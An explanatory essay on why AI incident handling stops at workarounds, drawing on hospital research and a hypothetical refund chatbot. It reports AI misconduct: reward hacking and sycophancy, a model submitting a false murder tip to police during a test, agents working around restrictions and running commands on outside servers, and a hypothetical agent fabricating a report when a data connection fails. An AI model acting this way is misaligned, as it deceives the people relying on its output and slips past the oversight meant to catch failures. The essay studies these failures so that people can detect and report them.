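# Why AI incident handling stops at workarounds, and how a fix reaches the system

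## What counts as a workaround and what counts as a change to the system

AI incident handling is the work an organisation does to notice a failure in one of its AI systems, limit the harm, find the cause, and change something so that the failure does not come back. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts in a way its developer or operator did not intend. If someone catches or corrects the failure before it does harm, the event is a near miss. Both labs, which train models, and deployers, which use models in their own products or work and usually cannot retrain them, do this work. It often stops once someone has got past the failure and the service is running again, even though the cause remains. Researchers who study hospitals and companies described this pattern well before language models came into use, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

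In a hypothetical case, an online shop gives refunds only within 30 days of purchase. Its support chatbot, which runs on an outside lab's model, tells a customer on day 45 that a full refund is on its way. That evening, an employee reading a sample of the day's chats spots the promise. If the employee reaches the customer before the customer relies on the promise, the shop has had a near miss.

A similar mistake cost Air Canada several hundred dollars. Its website chatbot told a passenger buying tickets to his grandmother's funeral that he could pay full fare and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. A Canadian tribunal held the airline to that promise, according to CBS News' *Air Canada chatbot costs airline discount it wrongly offered customer*.

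The shop's responses can range from retyping one reply to rewriting the rule on what the bot may decide. Its options depend on how a model reaches a customer.

### How a lab trains, tests and releases a model

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its Claude model lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant. OpenAI, the lab behind ChatGPT, described its procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Engineers first fine-tune the model on examples of ideal responses. Then they run reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. The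 signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

A training environment is a task with an automatic score that a lab uses to train a model. Sometimes a model can get a high score without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. Fortune (2026) illustrates this with cheating on an assessment. Similarly, a support model scored on customers' ratings could learn to promise refunds, because people rate a promised refund highly.

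OpenAI next tests the new version with methods including fixed sets of questions, hands-on sessions with expert staff, safety evaluations, and A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and the lab compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's. Only some of these tests are release-blocking, meaning that a failure stops the release. In spring 2025, OpenAI's blocking evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while its tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception served more to track progress. A false refund promise is a hallucination, so a poor score on tests for such errors would probably not have stopped a launch under those rules.

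When the lab releases the new version, it adds it to its own app and offers it to deployers, whose software sends the model text and receives replies. The deployer adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. The deployer can edit this prompt in minutes, but the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, stay fixed. So the model doesn't learn from the employee's correction of the chatbot's promise unless somebody later collects that exchange as training data.

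### Seven responses to one bad promise

| Response | Who can make it | How fast | What it costs | Which future failures it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the reply by hand | Any support employee | Minutes | A little staff time, again for every bad reply | None |
| Edit the system prompt | The deployer's product team | Minutes to hours | Little money, some risk of side effects on other replies | Similar promises, when the model follows the instruction |
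| Add an output filter | The deployer's engineers, or the lab | Days | Upkeep, and good replies that the filter blocks | Promises in a form the filter recognises |
| Roll the model back | The lab; a deployer only among versions still on offer | About a day | The newer version's improvements | Faults that came with the newer version, until the next update |
| Add a test | The deployer for its bot, the lab for its model | Days to weeks | Writing and maintaining the test, delayed releases | Release of any version that fails, if failure blocks release |
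| Change the training | The lab | Weeks to months | Computing, researchers' time, delay | Much of the class of false promises, for every deployer, if the reward fits the aim |
| Change the rule on what the bot may decide | The deployer's management | A day to months | Staff to take over the decisions, slower service | Refund decisions by the bot, whichever model runs it |

The times for the shop are rough guesses, but there are some real ones for labs. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT's model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt. On Monday they began rolling back to the earlier version, which took around 24 hours.

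Responses to problems in training are on a different scale. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on one model in February 2026 after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April, the company froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month so that staff could overhaul them.

Quick responses work up to a point. OpenAI credited the Sunday-night prompt edit with reducing much of the harm. Anthropic reported in its system card that safety instructions in the system prompt improved how its newest model handled harmful requests in the company's own app. But filters don't change the model itself. According to the same system card, the publicly available Claude Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5.1, which is restricted to vetted users. They differ only in their safeguards, so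 the model behind Fable still has any abilities its filters block.

Filters can also block too much, and Anthropic accepts that Fable's will block some harmless requests in exchange for a safety margin. The shop would face the same tradeoff, because a filter that catches every reply that promises money will also block the bot's correct reply when a customer on day 12 asks about a refund the shop owes.

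Deployers have fewer options than the table's seven rows suggest. They can roll back only to versions that the lab still runs. Some have been able to train a lab's model a little by fine-tuning it on their own examples, but OpenAI will stop letting customers create fine-tuning jobs themselves on 6 January 2027, according to its retirement schedule for developers. Models already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires their base model, according to a company email quoted in a customer's forum post, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

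The last row needs more than a written rule. If the shop's managers rule that the chatbot may not grant refunds but change nothing else, the bot can still tell a customer that a refund is coming, and the customer can still believe it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a Syracuse law journal article on customer-service bots, distinguishes actual authority, which lies in the protocols and scripts a company has given the program, from apparent authority, which arises when the company's conduct leads a reasonable customer to rely on what the program tells them. A bot with the company's branding and an official support role may well have apparent authority without actual authority. The shop would have to build its rule into the service to make it effective, for instance by sending every refund question to a person before the bot answers.

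A workaround gets past a failure without removing its cause. A system change alters tests, training, design or standing rules so that a class of failures becomes less likely. The first four rows of the table are usually workarounds and the last three are usually system changes, but the classification depends on the cause of the failure, so the same edit can be either. If the shop's system prompt still contained last year's 60-day refund policy, editing the prompt removes the cause without retraining. If the model over-promises because its training rewarded pleasing people, the same edit fixes only one symptom. Adding a test does little beyond measuring the problem if failing it has no consequence.

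### Whether anyone goes after the cause

The table sorts responses by what changes. They can also be sorted by what the person who met the failure does after the immediate task is back on track. Tucker and Edmondson (2003) drew this distinction in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, from watching nurses at work. First-order problem solving only compensates for a failure so that the task can go on, while second-order problem solving also acts on the cause. Because nurses had almost no spare time, Tucker and Edmondson counted any behaviour that called attention to the problem as second-order, even if someone else had to investigate.

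By that standard, the shop's employee can do second-order problem solving without changing the model. Writing to the customer is first-order, but also telling the product team that the bot is inventing refunds makes the response second-order. At that point only one reply has changed, and the message to the product team makes a deeper fix possible but doesn't guarantee one.

Silent correction is fixing an error, one's own or another's, without recording it or telling anyone. *Fix and forget or fix and report* (Hewitt and Chreim, 2015), an interview study of staff at a Canadian hospital, gives a small example. Some nurses would open five or six dried-out alcohol swabs until they found a wet one, then carry on. Eventually somebody asked a nursing leader why all the swabs were dry. Opening more swabs got the nurses a usable one, but only the question gave the hospital a chance to find out what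 was wrong with its supply.

Engineers, like front-line staff, can fix a problem without recording it. Someone at the shop might add a line about refunds to the system prompt and not log the change. Six months later, a colleague tidying the prompt sees no reason for the line and deletes it, and the refund promises start again.

### Whether anyone questions the goal

The other pair of terms, single-loop and double-loop learning, comes from Chris Argyris, a Harvard professor who studied how organisations learn. In an organisation, single-loop learning corrects an error within existing goals and assumptions, while double-loop learning revises the goals or assumptions that produced the error. *Teaching Smart People How to Learn* (Argyris, 1991) illustrates the difference with a thermostat. A thermostat that turns on the heat whenever the room drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit is doing single-loop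 learning. If it could ask why it was set to 68, and then explore whether another temperature would heat the room more economically, it would be doing double-loop learning.

Single-loop learning can be the right response. If the 30-day rule is sound and the bot merely breaks it, the shop needs a bot that follows the rule. Argyris (1982) observed in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* that most organisational learning is single-loop, because its purpose is to get the job done "within stated policy guidelines". He put quality control systems in the same category. A release-blocking evaluation is a form of quality control, so it will normally be single-loop too, comparing a model with a standard that somebody has already chosen.

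A fix can be second-order problem solving and still be single-loop learning. Suppose the lab behind the shop's chatbot investigates and finds that customer ratings carried a lot of weight in the reward, and that promises of money earned high ratings. It adds a penalty for false promises and retrains the model. This expensive fix is second-order problem solving because the lab has traced a cause and acted on it. It is still single-loop learning because the lab hasn't questioned the aim of having customers leave the chat pleased. The next version may please them in another way, perhaps with warm, vague assurances that the penalty doesn't cover. In double-loop learning, the lab would start by asking whether end-of-chat ratings should be a target at all, or whether a chatbot should discuss exceptions to a refund policy.

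OpenAI's sycophantic update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

Double-loop learning can also be cheap. The shop's manager reads the chat, wonders why a customer whose suitcase broke on day 45 should get nothing, and extends the refund period to 60 days. No engineer has touched the model, and the bot's promise has become company policy. (The bot may of course promise a refund on day 75, so the shop still has its other problem.)

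Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, propose a way to check which kind of learning a failure calls for. They argue that organisations often record an AI incident as one more prohibition or guardrail, and they use a customer-service case to show what this loses. A policy tells the bot to empathise with upset customers before discussing a solution, but one customer wants a refund figure and grows angrier with each round of sympathy. Concluding that empathy was wrong is a lesson about the action and leads to another ban, whereas concluding that the bot misjudged what this customer needed identifies something to find out next time.

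Li and Zhao then recommend that the organisation ask whether the factors already in its rules can explain the failure. If they can, adjusting a threshold may be enough. Otherwise, the rules are missing a factor. This check is more useful than an instruction to "learn from the incident", though it doesn't match Argyris's loops exactly, because a new factor can serve an old goal. Their paper is conceptual and gives no count of how often organisations get this wrong.

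For a lab, the goals and assumptions most worth questioning are in its deployment doctrine, the standing rules under which an organisation trains, tests, releases and runs models. The employee who read the chat has no access to those rules and has probably never seen them. Hand corrections, prompt edits, filters and rollbacks leave the tests, the training and the doctrine unchanged unless someone brings the failure to the people who can change them. But once the customer has an apology and the prompt has a new line, nothing at the shop looks broken any more.

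## Why capable people stop at the workaround

An employee who corrects the chatbot's reply and tells nobody may still be capable and hardworking. Tucker and Edmondson studied nurses who left the causes of most failures alone, and they considered and rejected laziness and lack of ability as explanations. They had picked eight of their nine hospitals for a reputation for excellent nursing, and all the nurses had worked on their unit for more than three years. Of the ten nurses they watched for a whole shift, nine stayed late without pay, for 45 minutes on average. One nurse woke at four in the morning and phoned the ward about something she had forgotten to pass on.

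### What the nurses did

Tucker and Edmondson observed 26 nurses for 239 hours and later interviewed twelve. They recorded 194 failures, of which 166 were problems and 28 were errors. A problem disrupts a task because something is missing or in the way, such as a broken pump or a medicine that hasn't arrived. An error is a task that someone does wrongly or needlessly when existing information could have prevented the mistake. For example, staff prepared a patient for a colonoscopy before the specialist had reviewed her case, and the specialist then cancelled the procedure.

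Nurses notice problems at once because they can't continue their work, but people don't notice their own errors while making them. That partly explains why problems made up 86% of what observers saw from the nurses' perspective.

For 93% of the problems, the nurse did what it took to continue the patient's care and nothing more. One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen, walked to another unit and took some from its supply. She brought back several sets so that her colleagues would have some too. It took a few minutes and cost almost nothing, but the other unit now had less linen, and whoever supplied the linen had no reason to think anything was wrong. (At other hospitals, nurses sometimes had missing supplies delivered by taxi.)

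When nurses needed help, they usually asked someone they were close to. They did so for 42% of the problems, and went to the person best placed to correct the problem for only 7%. Asking someone close spared them awkward conversations with doctors and managers and protected their reputation for coping.

Only 7% of responses counted as second-order problem solving, even though a single phone call was enough to qualify. A cancer nurse made one such call after a sleeping two-year-old was transferred to her ward in his specialised intensive-care bed. The intensive-care staff soon wanted the bed back. She returned it, but she also rang their manager to explain the mistake, so that the manager could talk to the new nurse who had made it. She began the call by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

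Coping with avoidable failures took 33 minutes of an average eight-hour shift, or about 7%. Tucker and Edmondson used 8% to estimate the cost at $256,000 a year for a 200-bed hospital. At 7%, the estimate would be about $220,000.

The sample wasn't meant to be representative, and about a third of the observation was at one small hospital, which Tucker and Edmondson judged typical of the nine. Their method could also have missed complaints that nurses saved for later meetings. But frequent small failures don't seem limited to these hospitals. In *Real-Time Reporting of Small Operational Failures in Nursing Care*, staff on five units recorded 2,391 failures on pocket cards over 429 shifts, a mean of 5.6 per 12 hours. Tucker and Edmondson's observers saw nearly ten per 12 hours. Different hospitals and definitions could explain the gap, and busy nurses may also write down less than an observer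 sees.

### Three virtues with a side effect

Most of the failures were simple, such as a regular meal arriving for a diabetic patient. Tucker and Edmondson blamed the habit of stopping at workarounds on three features of hospital work that a good manager might be proud of.

One reason is individual vigilance, the professional norm that a nurse takes personal responsibility for whatever threatens her patient. Most patients would want such a nurse, but the norm also encourages her to solve her own problem without considering the rest of the hospital. When an item is missing, she borrows it from elsewhere and creates a shortage there.

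Hospitals also try to run each unit efficiently. Nurses are expensive and scarce, and paying for idle hours looks wasteful. But without idle hours, nobody has time to find out why the linen ran out. The nurse is busy all day, partly with avoidable rework.

The third feature is empowerment, which here means that units run without a manager's daily help. This removes the people with the standing to settle disputes between departments, even though it looks like trust in skilled staff. The loss is serious because 91% of the problems came from breakdowns in getting information or materials to the nurse. She saw the effects on her ward, but the problems often started in the pharmacy or the stores.

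Professional pride is another factor. In *I know I shouldn't but …*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) studied medication rounds at two Australian hospitals, with 113 participants. Nurses saw workarounds as both a mark of expertise and rule-breaking, and many would discuss them only in hushed tones. At one hospital, the software showed an overdue-medicine alert beside the patient's name, where colleagues could see it, and nurses took it as a sign of personal failure. At the other, where the alert appeared only inside the patient's chart and a team shared the work, nurses mostly treated it as a reminder. Some nurses marked late medicines as "delayed", which removed the alert but did not get the medicine to the patient any sooner.

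Debono and colleagues don't regard every workaround as a mistake. Nurses often left the computer trolley outside an infectious patient's room, against the rules, to avoid spreading the infection. This made medication errors more likely, so they devised further workarounds to check the patient's identity. Banning the first workaround would have exposed other patients to infection.

### How the habit sustains itself

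Tucker and Edmondson combined these observations in a feedback model. A barrier, such as the missing linen, prompts a workaround, which removes the barrier and lets care continue. Engineers call this a balancing loop because the response cancels the disturbance that triggered it. But the underlying cause remains and eventually produces another barrier.

The workaround also makes people less likely to tackle the cause, for three reasons. The simplest is that it takes time. A nurse can't investigate the supply problem while she is fetching linen.

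Gratification is a subtler reason people stop at the workaround. Seven of the nine nurses who discussed it said they felt gratified when they found a way around an obstacle. One said that getting supplies for patients let her have a positive effect on someone's life. A nurse who has solved a problem alone and felt good about it has less reason to involve anyone else.

Burnout takes longer to develop. Months of small obstacles tire people out, and tired people put less effort into fixing the causes of problems. More causes then remain, so people meet more obstacles, use more workarounds and become more exhausted. In the model, this is a reinforcing loop, where each round makes the next one worse. Because of this delay, a ward can look stable for a long time while its staff wear out.

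Managers matter when a nurse does try to address the cause of a problem, because her effort reduces future failures only if the organisation responds. A response also encourages her to try again, and without one she learns not to bother. One nurse recalled that colleagues used to suggest changes, but "No one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying." About 70% of the nurses interviewed believed that their manager expected them to handle daily disruptions on their own, and one predicted that the reply to a small problem would be "Solve it yourself." A manager who replies this way will hear about fewer problems and may conclude that the ward has fewer.

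The model also includes two opposing influences: practical support from managers and psychological safety, which is the belief that one can speak up without ridicule or punishment.

Tucker and Edmondson built the model from observations and interviews and didn't measure each link separately, so it is better read as a set of connected hypotheses. Other research supports some of the links. Debono and colleagues cite research in which exhausted nurses with little autonomy used more workarounds, although this correlation can't show which came first. The claim that easy workarounds keep people quiet is easier to test, because an experimenter can make a workaround harder.

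### Making the workaround harder

Tucker did this in a simulated ward, where professional nurses prepared medicines for several patients without knowing that supplies were missing. They could borrow another patient's medicine or use a syringe marked in the wrong units. In the pilot, only 36% worked around the problems successfully, according to *Anita Tucker of Harvard Business School tests how nurses handle mistakes* (2013), a blogger's summary of the working paper. The rest refused to try or made a mistake, in some cases giving ten times the intended dose.

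A second post, *Anita Tucker nurse study #2* (2013), reports that 92% of nurses in the pilot spoke up, but only about a third of those wanted to improve the process. The others were trying to get what they needed or explaining why they hadn't finished. So roughly 30% of the nurses spoke up to improve the process, far above the 7% of responses on real wards. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since one counts people and the other counts responses, and nurses in a simulation have no real patient waiting.

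The main experiments appear in *The Impact of Workaround Difficulty on Frontline Employees’ Response to Operational Failures*. Nurses were missing two supplies that a small pharmacy had. Tucker randomly placed half of them near the pharmacy and half far away. All the nurses also had risky supplies within reach that hospital policy forbade them to use. The nurses far from the pharmacy were more likely to suggest an improvement, as the feedback model predicts, but less likely to choose a workaround that policy allowed.

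A second experiment varied both the nurses' distance from the pharmacy and their access to the process owner, the person responsible for the supply process. Among nurses far from the pharmacy, those with good access used more of the permitted workarounds than those with poor access. *Work Design Drivers of Organizational Learning about Operational Failures* (Tucker, 2014), an earlier abstract of the research, reports that when workarounds were difficult and nurses were offered no help, some turned to the workaround associated with a tenfold overdose of insulin. It also reports that teaching nurses to see operational failures as waste prompted suggestions even when nothing blocked the workaround.

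These results support part of Tucker and Edmondson's explanation. Nurses randomly assigned to a harder workaround made more suggestions, so convenience does seem to suppress them. But making a workaround harder can be dangerous if the task still has to be done.

### Why prevention earns no credit

Managers could break the cycle by giving people time to work on causes. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) use more than a dozen case studies, in industries from chemicals to telecommunications, to explain why managers often don't. In their model, output depends on the hours people work and on the capability of the process, meaning how much each hour produces. Longer hours raise output immediately. Improving the process first takes hours away from production and raises output only later, after a few months for a simple machine or several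 years for product development.

When managers cut improvement work, output rises at once because people spend the saved hours on production, while neglected machines and procedures deteriorate slowly. By the time output falls, managers may no longer connect the fall with the cut, so they ask for more effort and cut improvement work again. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

Managers also misread the evidence. In one example from the paper, a manager presses each worker for six more productive hours a week. Workers find two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and four by skipping training and improvement. The manager sees six extra hours and concludes that people had been slacking for all of them, three times the real figure. When performance later drops, the earlier gain looks like proof that pressure works.

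Rewards strengthen the habit. People can see who rescued a failing project, but when someone prevents a failure, there is no event to point to. Companies in the study therefore promoted the rescuers, who then favoured people like themselves. One project leader said he had advanced this way. Other engineers learned to hide trouble, and at one company they called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club".

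A refinery in Lima, Ohio, then owned by BP, was burning off butane that it could have saved. People on the team had known about the waste and how to fix it for eight years before they did the work. The fix took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Repenning and Sterman attribute the delay to a belief that there was no time or money for improvement and that nothing the team did would matter.

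That belief had some basis, because improvement does cost more at first. Maintenance costs at Lima rose by 30% in the first six months of its improvement programme. When the chemical company Du Pont ran a similar programme, maintenance costs at participating plants fell by an average of 20%, while costs at 23 comparable plants rose by 7%. This wasn't a randomised trial, so keener managers at the participating plants may explain some of the difference.

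### Forty hours and forty faults

A team can be busy all week and never fix anything. In a made-up example, a team has 40 working hours a week and a product with 40 faults. Each fault causes one failure a week, which takes an hour to work around, so workarounds fill the week. A permanent fix takes 16 hours. The team never starts one because it would have to leave 16 failures unhandled. Its manager sees the team respond promptly to all 40 incidents each week.

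Now another department lends the team 8 hours a week for permanent fixes. Each fix takes 16 hours, so the team removes one fault every two weeks. Each fix then saves an hour a week, so after 16 weeks it has saved as much time as it took. By week 16, the team has removed eight faults and freed eight hours a week. It can then return the borrowed hours and keep fixing faults at the same pace, finishing in week 80. If it keeps the borrowed hours and also spends every freed hour on fixes, it finishes in about 30 weeks.

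Products change, so suppose one new fault arrives each week. With 8 borrowed hours, the team removes only half a fault a week, so the list grows. If workarounds take priority, the list grows faster and faster, because each additional fault takes an hour away from fixing. In the table, the hours available for fixes are the team's 40 plus the borrowed hours, minus one for each fault.

| Hours lent per week | Faults at start | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | After 12 weeks |
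|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 44 | 48 | 52 |
| 8 | 40 | 42 | 45 | 49 |
| 16 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 40 | 39 | 38 | 36 |

By week 12, workarounds have taken up all 8 hours set aside for repairs. Setting aside 16 hours holds the list steady, and 20 hours clears it in about 40 weeks. Reserving a few hours for repairs, which many organisations would think of first, can therefore fail because the hours are too few.

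The outcome also depends on how many faults the team starts with. With an 8-hour loan and 31 faults, the team would have 17 hours for fixes and the number of faults would slowly fall, but with 33 faults it would have 15 hours and the number would slowly rise. Repenning, Gonçalves and Black (2001), in *Past the Tipping Point*, found a similar threshold in a simulation of a product development team. The team recovered from a one-off 20% increase in workload, but a 25% increase left it permanently firefighting, even after the workload had returned to normal. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, just as the break-even of 32 faults depends on the numbers chosen here.

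The example also shows when a workaround is the better choice. If a harmless fault occurs once a year and takes an hour to work around, a 16-hour fix would take 16 years to save the time spent on it. This calculation counts only staff time, however, and a rare fault that can injure someone may be worth fixing almost regardless of how long it takes.

### How far this carries over to AI teams

Engineers can change many of their own tools, whereas nurses mostly can't redesign the pharmacy's deliveries, so permanent fixes could take engineers much less time. If a fix took 4 hours in the example, an 8-hour loan would remove two faults a week, comfortably faster than new ones arrive.

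The same freedom also makes workarounds easier. Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five practitioners who build products on language models, including banking chatbots and call-centre tools. When users found a new failure, teams typically added a rule to the prompt and ran a quick check. "If we could fix it with prompting, we did," said one, who had spent two months adjusting prompts before settling for the result. Five interviews can't establish how common this is. Prompting was also sometimes the right repair, because a general-purpose model doesn't know a particular bank's policies until somebody writes them down. But an engineer who sees the output improve within minutes feels the same gratification as the nurse, whether or not the edit fixed the cause.

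Engineers' workarounds can also outlast the faults they were built for. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), an interview study of machine-learning engineers, describes teams that responded to bugs by adding filters on top of their models. One engineer said that removing a model's filters was too risky even after the model had improved, because other things might break. In the 40-hour example, such a filter would keep taking up the team's time after the fault was gone, whereas a nurse's borrowed linen leaves nothing to maintain.

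The closest parallel with hospitals is that the cause often lies in another department. A cancer nurse told Tucker and Edmondson that her daily problems came from central supply and housekeeping, outside her unit. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who respond to an alert by matching error flags across systems, contacting upstream teams and consulting domain experts. Its focus groups, with 37 practitioners from six organisations, mostly concerned conventional prediction systems, not chatbots. Credit was also hard to establish there. One participant said it was hard to trace a model change to business results that appear only at the end of a long chain.

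AI teams may be worse off than nurses in one respect. Leest and colleagues stress that machine-learning systems fail silently, by making wrong decisions instead of crashing. A nurse who has no linen notices because the bed can't be made, but when a chatbot wrongly promises a refund, the customer leaves happy and the team may not notice the error. Many AI failures are therefore more like the 28 errors Tucker and Edmondson recorded than the 166 problems. The nursing evidence applies best to failures that an AI team notices, through a complaint or a broken feature, because a failure nobody notices doesn't get a workaround.

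Tucker's experiments suggest caution about simply making prompts harder to edit. An engineer under pressure might report the cause, or might find a less visible way round the restriction. Her results favour combining the restriction with easy access to whoever owns the process. For a deployer, that person may work at the lab. If an engineer can change the prompt in ten minutes but would wait weeks for the lab to reply, the lab will probably never hear about the failure.

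## Getting quiet corrections on the record

An organisation can look for the cause of a failure only if someone other than the person who fixed it knows about it. In the hospital with the dry alcohol swabs, that seldom happened. Hewitt and Chreim interviewed 40 people connected with its general internal medicine department, including 15 nurses, about safety problems they could solve themselves. Most solved the problem and forgot about it, and only a few described filing a report afterwards.

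Staff could open the reporting system on any networked device, and the hospital's instructions asked for reports of potential as well as actual harm. The instructions therefore already covered most of what staff weren't reporting. The interviewees gave three kinds of reason for not reporting.

One reason for not reporting was that nobody had come to harm. One nurse described grabbing the wrong bag of intravenous fluid on a busy shift, noticing and putting it back. The nurse knew that this counted as a near miss, but said that staff would "drown in paperwork" if they reported every one. Some people applied the same reasoning after a mistake had reached the patient. When a patient received short-acting insulin instead of long-acting, the team caught the mistake early and checked the patient's blood sugar. A junior doctor concluded that it didn't need a report.

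Others saw the problem as a one-off. A nurse who couldn't make sense of a doctor's order would phone the doctor, get the dose and give the right medicine. A report wouldn't have helped that patient, but it might have helped the next nurse who received an unclear order.

Finally, some failures were so frequent that people had stopped seeing them as failures. Requests for scans got lost "all the time", so staff delivered them by hand. When the interviewer asked whether keeping a patient two extra days over incomplete paperwork was a major event, a physician replied that it happened all the time. This is probably the most damaging reason, because it keeps the most common failures out of the reports.

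The study covered one department and focused on problems that staff could fix, so it can't show what share of all incidents goes unreported. But the pattern also appears elsewhere. A scoping review, *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, includes an Australian study in which all twelve clinicians interviewed thought that staff underreported near misses, and only two had reported any error in the past year.

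### Where AI failures disappear

Users of AI products have even more ways to fix a failure quietly. A user who gets a bad answer can reword the question and get a good one. The user is satisfied, and the deployer's logs contain two ordinary requests. An employee who drafts letters with a model might correct a wrong date in one before sending it. The correction stays in the employee's word processor, so the lab that trained the model never sees it.

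Alerts can also disappear when a reviewer with a long queue closes a genuine one as a false alarm, as some reviewers at Anthropic did with alerts about flawed training environments.

An AI system's work is easier to record than a hospital ward's, because software can keep a transcript of everything a model reads and writes. But a person or program still has to read the transcripts. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards.

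The volume of transcripts is part of the reason. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which the company began after an earlier, narrower search missed an incident from January. Software selected 9.2 million for closer review, still far more than people could read, so Claude did that review.

The remedy depends on whether anyone noticed the failure. The user and the employee both knew the model had made a mistake, so an easy way to report it might have been enough. If a failure is recorded only in a log that nobody reads, a report button won't help, and the organisation needs better monitoring.

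### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, in an automated test at Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form. It claimed to remember "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the website gave no description of the killer.

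The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached investigators. The spam label spared detectives a false lead, but it also meant that no detective would try to trace the sender, which was the most likely way for anyone to find out.

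Anthropic's instructions for the test help explain why the failure was easy to miss. According to the company's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, entering personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but didn't forbid it to fill in and submit a form. The model performed its assigned task on a web page, so a check for task completion would probably have recorded a success.

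Anthropic published the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), two days after telling the police. The report also covers cases in which models ran commands on an outside server or got round restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies, all of which Anthropic notified. It described the real-world impact as minimal. The police, however, called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

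Anthropic has said that it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Anthropic can therefore restore access once it can detect the behaviour, without first showing that its models have stopped. This is reasonable because staff can test a monitor on known examples, but nobody can prove that a model will never misbehave. In the meantime, the company can't see how its models behave on live websites during those evaluations.

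### When an agent works around a broken task

Most of the behaviour in the October report was what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. The models were acting as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser. An agent that works around an obstacle resembles the nurse who took linen from another unit, because the job gets done and whoever is responsible for the obstacle doesn't hear about it.

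Suppose the online shop has an agent compile a list of overdue refunds from the payment system every Monday. One week the connection fails. The agent could stop and say so, or it could piece together a plausible list from customers' emails and deliver it on time. In the second case, the manager would see a normal-looking list and have no reason to suspect that the connection was down or that some customers were missing, so the list could be wrong for months.

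The same thing can spoil a test. Anthropic warns that agents often look for workarounds when a task can't be completed, and it asks its outside testers to check beforehand that each task is solvable. If an agent "passes" an impossible test, the testers get a misleading score and may miss the fault in the test.

An agent's workaround usually leaves a trace in the transcript, unlike the nurse's walk to the other unit. Staff can look for it there if they are willing to treat a finished task as a possible failure. They can also ask the agent to end each job with a list of the obstacles it met and how it handled them. They would need to check some of these lists against the transcripts, because an agent may leave things out.

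None of this will help much if the shop treats every unfinished task as a failure by the agent. "I stopped because the payment system was unavailable" has to count as an acceptable result. Anthropic takes this approach when testers ask a model to try to escape a closed test environment, and recommends telling the model to stop and report if it succeeds.

### What to write down

A note that the bot "got a refund wrong" is of little use to an engineer who reads it three weeks later. The Canadian hospital's form asked for a factual account of the event and the patient's medical record number, which let reviewers look up the patient. For an AI system, the record should let an engineer run the same case again. The table shows what the shop might record about the refund promised on day 45.

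| Part of the record | Entry for the refund promise | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and its settings | Checking whether the fault arrived with an update |
| Context | The system prompt in use that day, the whole chat, and any policy documents the software supplied | Running the case again |
| Output | The bot's exact words | Judging the error without relying on a paraphrase |
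| Correction | "Emailed the customer at 18:40 to withdraw the promise" | Seeing that only this reply has changed |
| People told | "Product team, 18:55, no reply yet" | Chasing an answer |

People often leave out the context, which may be the most important part. If the system prompt still contained an old 60-day policy, an engineer who tests the model without that prompt will find nothing wrong.

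Even with the full context, one rerun without the error proves little, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the bot makes the false promise in one chat out of 20, an engineer who runs the case ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it.

Software should fill in the first three rows, because employees may not know the answers. *Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden*, an analysis of reports about health IT systems, found that reporters left some fields empty and generally showed little knowledge of the systems. At the shop, a button beside each reply could attach the version, context and output. The employee would add only the correction and who was told. The chat may contain a customer's personal details, so the shop should also limit who can open the record and how long it is stored.

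The form doesn't need a box for the cause. The employee who catches the promise can't tell whether it came from the prompt or the training, and an early guess could mislead whoever investigates.

### Which near misses to record

The Canadian hospital wanted staff to report any circumstance that involved harm or potential harm, which could cover almost anything on a busy ward. A nurse educator there told Hewitt and Chreim that staff did not agree on what a near miss was. Recording everything would also overwhelm the people who read the reports. Hewitt and Chreim acknowledge this objection and note that most studies call for better criteria on what to report.

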